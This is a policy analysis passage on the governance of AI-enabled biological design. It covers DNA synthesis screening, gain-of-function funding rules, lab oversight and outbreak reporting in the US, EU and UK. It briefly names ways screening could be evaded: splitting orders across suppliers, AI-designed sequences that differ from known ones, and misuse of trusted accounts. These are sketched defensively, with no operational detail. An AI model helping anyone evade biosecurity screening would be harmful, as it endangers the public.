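Hardly any of these rules cover specialised design tools. California's law and the AI Act's duties target models that can do many kinds of task, which generally excludes tools that only design proteins. The AI Act also exempts models developed solely for scientific research.

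American research policy takes a similar approach. In July 2026 the White House issued the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a pathogen or toxin more harmful in ways that could have serious consequences for society, for example by helping it spread or resist a vaccine. The ban covers purely computational research, including the use of software to design a new biological agent, only if the work involves a country, institution or person the government has listed as a concern. The policy also applies if a scientist then asks for federal money to make the agent.

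The White House will also convene officials from several agencies to monitor advances in AI and biology. This is the clearest assignment of the subject to anyone in the federal government, but the policy gives the group no task beyond monitoring and no stated power to demand information from developers or delay a release. The administration is also promoting AI in research through its Genesis Mission programme, which Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes alongside the policy.

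There is a good argument for leaving computational work out. Most of it is harmless, and the Congressional Research Service points out that nobody can be sure a sequence designed by AI works until somebody makes and tests it. But designs are easy to copy, so if a scientist publishes a dangerous one, later refusing to fund the laboratory work will not stop a reader elsewhere from attempting it.

Some developers restrict access voluntarily. Teran describes companies that let customers use a design tool through a website but keep the model private, so they can refuse a customer or withdraw a feature. A university that lets anyone download its tool loses that control. But keeping a model private also makes it harder for outsiders to find out what the tool can do. Some researchers would rather restrict the pathogen data most useful for training such tools, which would have to happen before developers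 used the data.

### DNA orders

The White House published its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026. It requires people and institutions with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from approved suppliers.

To win approval, a supplier must screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST writes the standards and maintains the list of dangerous sequences, while the health department, working with the Department of Agriculture, publishes the list of approved suppliers. The CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, explains that this approval process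 largely replaces a system in which suppliers vouched for themselves.

New benchtop machines must refuse any job that verified software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. NIST will also test suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them, which the government did not do under the voluntary guidance of 2010. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

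The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It puts duties on suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on the developers of AI models or design tools. The suppliers' duty is indirect, since a company that doesn't want federally funded customers can ignore the policy.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. *A risk-based framework* estimates that about 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens is done without federal funding. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and other customers may decide to screen everyone, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that nothing requires them to. Its analysts also point out that NIST's duties depend on funding and that a later president could revise the policy.

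Specialists welcomed the policy but found other weaknesses, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report of an article in *Science*. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned that someone could order many short pieces of DNA from different suppliers. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, noted that many benchtop machines are already in use. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy these back or replace them.

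Congress could extend screening to the whole market. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 3741, on 29 January. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require DNA suppliers to screen their orders and customers, as Bergeson and Hutton (2026) explain in *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. Its provisions also include audits, faster review for trusted institutions and exemptions for clearly harmless materials, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

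A similar bill, H.R. 10197, is before the House of Representatives. Neither bill had become law by 12 November, and both will lapse if Congress does not pass them by the end of its term in early January 2027. Teran reports concern that screening under the Senate bill, which compares orders with known sequences, could miss an AI-designed sequence that works like a dangerous one but looks different. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants the final law to require NIST to test screening software against AI-designed sequences.

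Mandatory screening of nucleic acid synthesis has unusually broad support. The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced an open letter in June from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American DNA manufacturers. The AI executives had little to lose, since they were asking for requirements on another industry. The manufacturers' support is more significant because they would have to do the screening, although they would also benefit if competitors could no longer save money by skipping it.

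California has a 2022 law on where its public universities buy synthetic DNA. Legislators in California and New York have introduced broader screening bills.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory for every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU. National authorities would audit suppliers, and fines could reach 5 per cent of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the act in 2027. Britain published detailed screening guidance in October 2024, but it is voluntary.

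Mehta and Hopkins argue that American rules could spread abroad without a treaty, because American buyers account for 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA purchases and foreign suppliers want to sell to them. They think rules for the whole American market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. The November policy will probably affect fewer orders, because many American buyers are drug companies that don't depend on federal grants. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that an outsider can identify.

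### Laboratories and outbreaks

Once someone has the DNA, the select-agent rules apply to every American laboratory, regardless of funding, but cover only listed pathogens and toxins. The July 2026 policy is broader because it covers experiments based on what they might produce, not on whether the organism is listed. Scientists must judge whether their work could be dangerous gain-of-function research, and a committee at their institution must assess any doubtful case. A new independent body then advises the agency that would fund the work.

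The policy lists the expertise this body needs, including microbiology, cybersecurity, ethics and law enforcement. AI is not on the list, although the body can add other subjects. Its members may therefore have to judge an experiment based on an AI design without anyone who understands how the model produced the design or how reliable it is.

An institution that receives federal life sciences money must check all of its life sciences research, including privately funded projects. Other institutions are only "strongly encouraged" to do the same, and according to a footnote, stopping all such research would take a new law. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. None of these rules specifically covers automated laboratories that take instructions from AI agents.

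The last step is outbreak response. State laws require doctors and laboratories to report certain diseases to health departments, which voluntarily share the information with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* says that health agencies often identify a threat only after it has begun to spread. It recommends more monitoring of wastewater and air, which could reveal an unfamiliar pathogen before doctors recognise a new disease.

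The World Health Organization's health regulations require governments to report a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. The regulations include no penalties, and the United States left the organisation in January 2026.

The rules at each step are:

| Step | Responsible body | Rule | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model, United States | Developers | Company policies and the White House accord | No |
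| AI model, California | Emergency services office and attorney general | State law on frontier AI | Yes, for the largest developers |
| AI model, EU | European Commission | AI Act | Yes |
| AI model, Britain | AI Security Institute, as a tester | Agreements with companies | No |
| Design tool, United States | Developers, with a White House group monitoring | No specific rule | No |
| Design tool, EU | European Commission, if the tool counts as a general model | AI Act | Rarely |
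| DNA order, United States | NIST, the health department and the Department of Agriculture | November 2026 screening policy | On federally funded buyers, fully from October 2027 |
| DNA order, EU | National authorities | Proposed Biotech Act | Not yet |
| DNA order, Britain | Suppliers and buyers | 2024 screening guidance | No |
| Laboratory, United States | CDC and the Department of Agriculture | Select-agent rules | Yes, for listed pathogens and toxins |
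| Laboratory, United States | Funding agencies and the new review body | July 2026 research policy | As a condition of federal funding |
| Outbreak, United States | State health departments, with CDC | State reporting laws | On doctors and laboratories |
| Outbreak, international | National governments | International Health Regulations | Yes, but without penalties |

### Causes of the gaps

Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026), in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, say the United States lacks clear, accountable oversight of biological risks. Giving one agency all the powers that exist today could close the gaps caused by divided authority, but not those caused by weak duties, because that agency would have no more power over a privately funded laboratory than NIST has now.

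Divided authority is the main problem when a customer splits an order among several suppliers. Each supplier might see only a few harmless-looking pieces, but someone who could compare all the orders might recognise what the pieces form together. The Belfer Center therefore recommends a central screening system. It would hold commercially valuable information about what drug companies are developing, so it would need strong security and the companies' trust.

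Reports of suspicious behaviour have a similar problem. DNA screeners must send flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. AI companies send incident reports to California or the European Commission, but a suspicious question would not normally count as an incident. If an AI company blocks someone's request about a virus and the same person orders related DNA a week later, nobody is responsible for connecting the two. Merging the offices that receive these reports would not help by itself, because the AI company would still have no duty to report the request.

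Most of the remaining gaps in the table are due to weak duties. Officials know that the rules do not cover private buyers, older benchtop machines or freely available design tools. They have left these out either because an executive policy works mainly through federal money or because they prefer voluntary measures. Only a legislature can change the reliance on federal money.

Other gaps exist because nobody knows enough to write a good rule. Scientists still cannot reliably tell from an unfamiliar sequence alone whether it would be dangerous. Developers have produced many tests of AI models, but experts told Teran that governments and companies have not agreed on what level of risk is acceptable, so there is no agreed way to act on a test score. A binding law could require companies to act at a certain score, but legislators would have to choose that score without good evidence.

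NIST is now officially responsible for one interaction risk, which is that AI-designed sequences could get past screening software. It is in charge of both the list of dangerous sequences and the tests of the software. Nanotechnology policy never assigned responsibility for a comparable risk so clearly. Whether NIST can do the job depends on its budget, and Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, warned that it has a lot to do in a short time.

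### Published lessons from nanotechnology

Andrew Maynard, who had criticised the EU's single definition of nanomaterials, wrote about AI in *Nature Nanotechnology* in 2023 with Sean Dudley, a colleague at Arizona State University. They argued that nanotechnology had benefited from early discussion among scientists, companies, campaigners, social researchers and officials, and that AI needed similarly broad involvement.

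The comparison is partly valid. Early discussion of nanotechnology led to research on toxicity and safer habits in some laboratories, but it did much less to produce binding rules. Nanomaterials entered the market product by product over many years, whereas an AI company can give millions of people a new capability in a day.

The largest difference from nanomaterials is the risk of deliberate misuse. People mostly worried about accidental exposure to nanomaterials, and publishing a hazard helped everyone avoid it. With pathogens, a detailed public discussion of what could go wrong may also help an attacker. This problem is a main subject of *Biotechnology and AI* (2026), a volume edited by Cummings, Trump and colleagues that grew out of a NATO workshop. The public can still be broadly involved, because citizens can debate who should bear a risk without seeing the technical details that a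 review body needs.

The volume's editors want flexible rules that can keep up with fast-moving science. This advice can be tested against the history of nanotechnology, even if the volume does not mention it. EPA took nine years to get from its voluntary programme to its reporting rule, which shows why speed matters. But flexibility is not enough. The 2010 guidance on DNA screening was flexible, and for years nobody made a serious effort to review it. Both American policies of 2026 call for a review at least every four years, which is an improvement but still slow for AI, since developers can replace their models within about a year.

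In a chapter on AI in biological design, Nichols (2026) calls for clearer definitions of such hybrid technologies and stronger authority over them. Experience with nanotechnology supports stronger authority, since regulators did best where companies needed permission to sell. It also shows the limits of definitions. A threshold of 10^26 operations, like the 100-nanometre limit, can help regulators decide what to examine, but not whether it is dangerous. A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as developers learn to get the same ability from less computing.

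### The case against tighter rules

Opponents of tighter rules can point out that the evidence of uplift in the laboratory is still weak, while the drawbacks of restricting research are already visible. Gronvall told *Science* that she thought the July policy was meant to "put a chill" on all infectious disease research (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who favours stricter controls on risky experiments, thought agencies could apply the policy too permissively or too restrictively.

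Changing a virus to learn which mutations would let it evade a vaccine may be dangerous, but it may also help scientists design the next vaccine. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports fears that limits on carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The policy permits the development of vaccines and other medical defences, but a cautious university may drop a project rather than risk losing its funding for five years. According to the lawyer Baer's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* (2026), the new obligations include review, certification, monitoring and reporting. Esvelt supports the DNA policy but expects it to add greatly to the work of university biosafety officers.

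Screening DNA orders is cheaper than reviewing research. Suppose suppliers receive a million orders a year, their software flags one in 100, and an expert spends an hour on each flagged order at $60 an hour. Review would then cost $600,000, or 60 cents per order received. The bigger burden might be the delay to experiments that depend on the 10,000 flagged orders, nearly all of them for legitimate work. Faster review for trusted institutions, as in S. 3741, would reduce the delays, but it would also help anyone who misused a trusted institution's account.

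Rules can also protect large companies from competition. Mehta and Hopkins warn that big DNA suppliers can afford compliance more easily than small ones, and may shape the rules to suit themselves. They suggest public standards and independent screening services, so that small suppliers don't have to build their own screening systems. For AI, both the California law and the AI Act reduce this problem by reserving their heaviest duties for developers of the most powerful models.

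The Belfer Center recommends many new rules but accepts that overreaching ones could slow American medicine and AI. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's contribution to biosecurity deserves at least as much attention as its dangers. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help whether an outbreak was natural or deliberate. This is a strong argument about priorities because the spending would be useful even if forecasts about AI turned out to be wrong.

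These objections are strongest against broad restrictions on experiments and on what scientists may ask an AI model. They are much weaker against extending DNA screening to private buyers, since the government is already paying to develop the standards and most large suppliers already screen. A supplier that checks a university's order can check a private company's in the same way.
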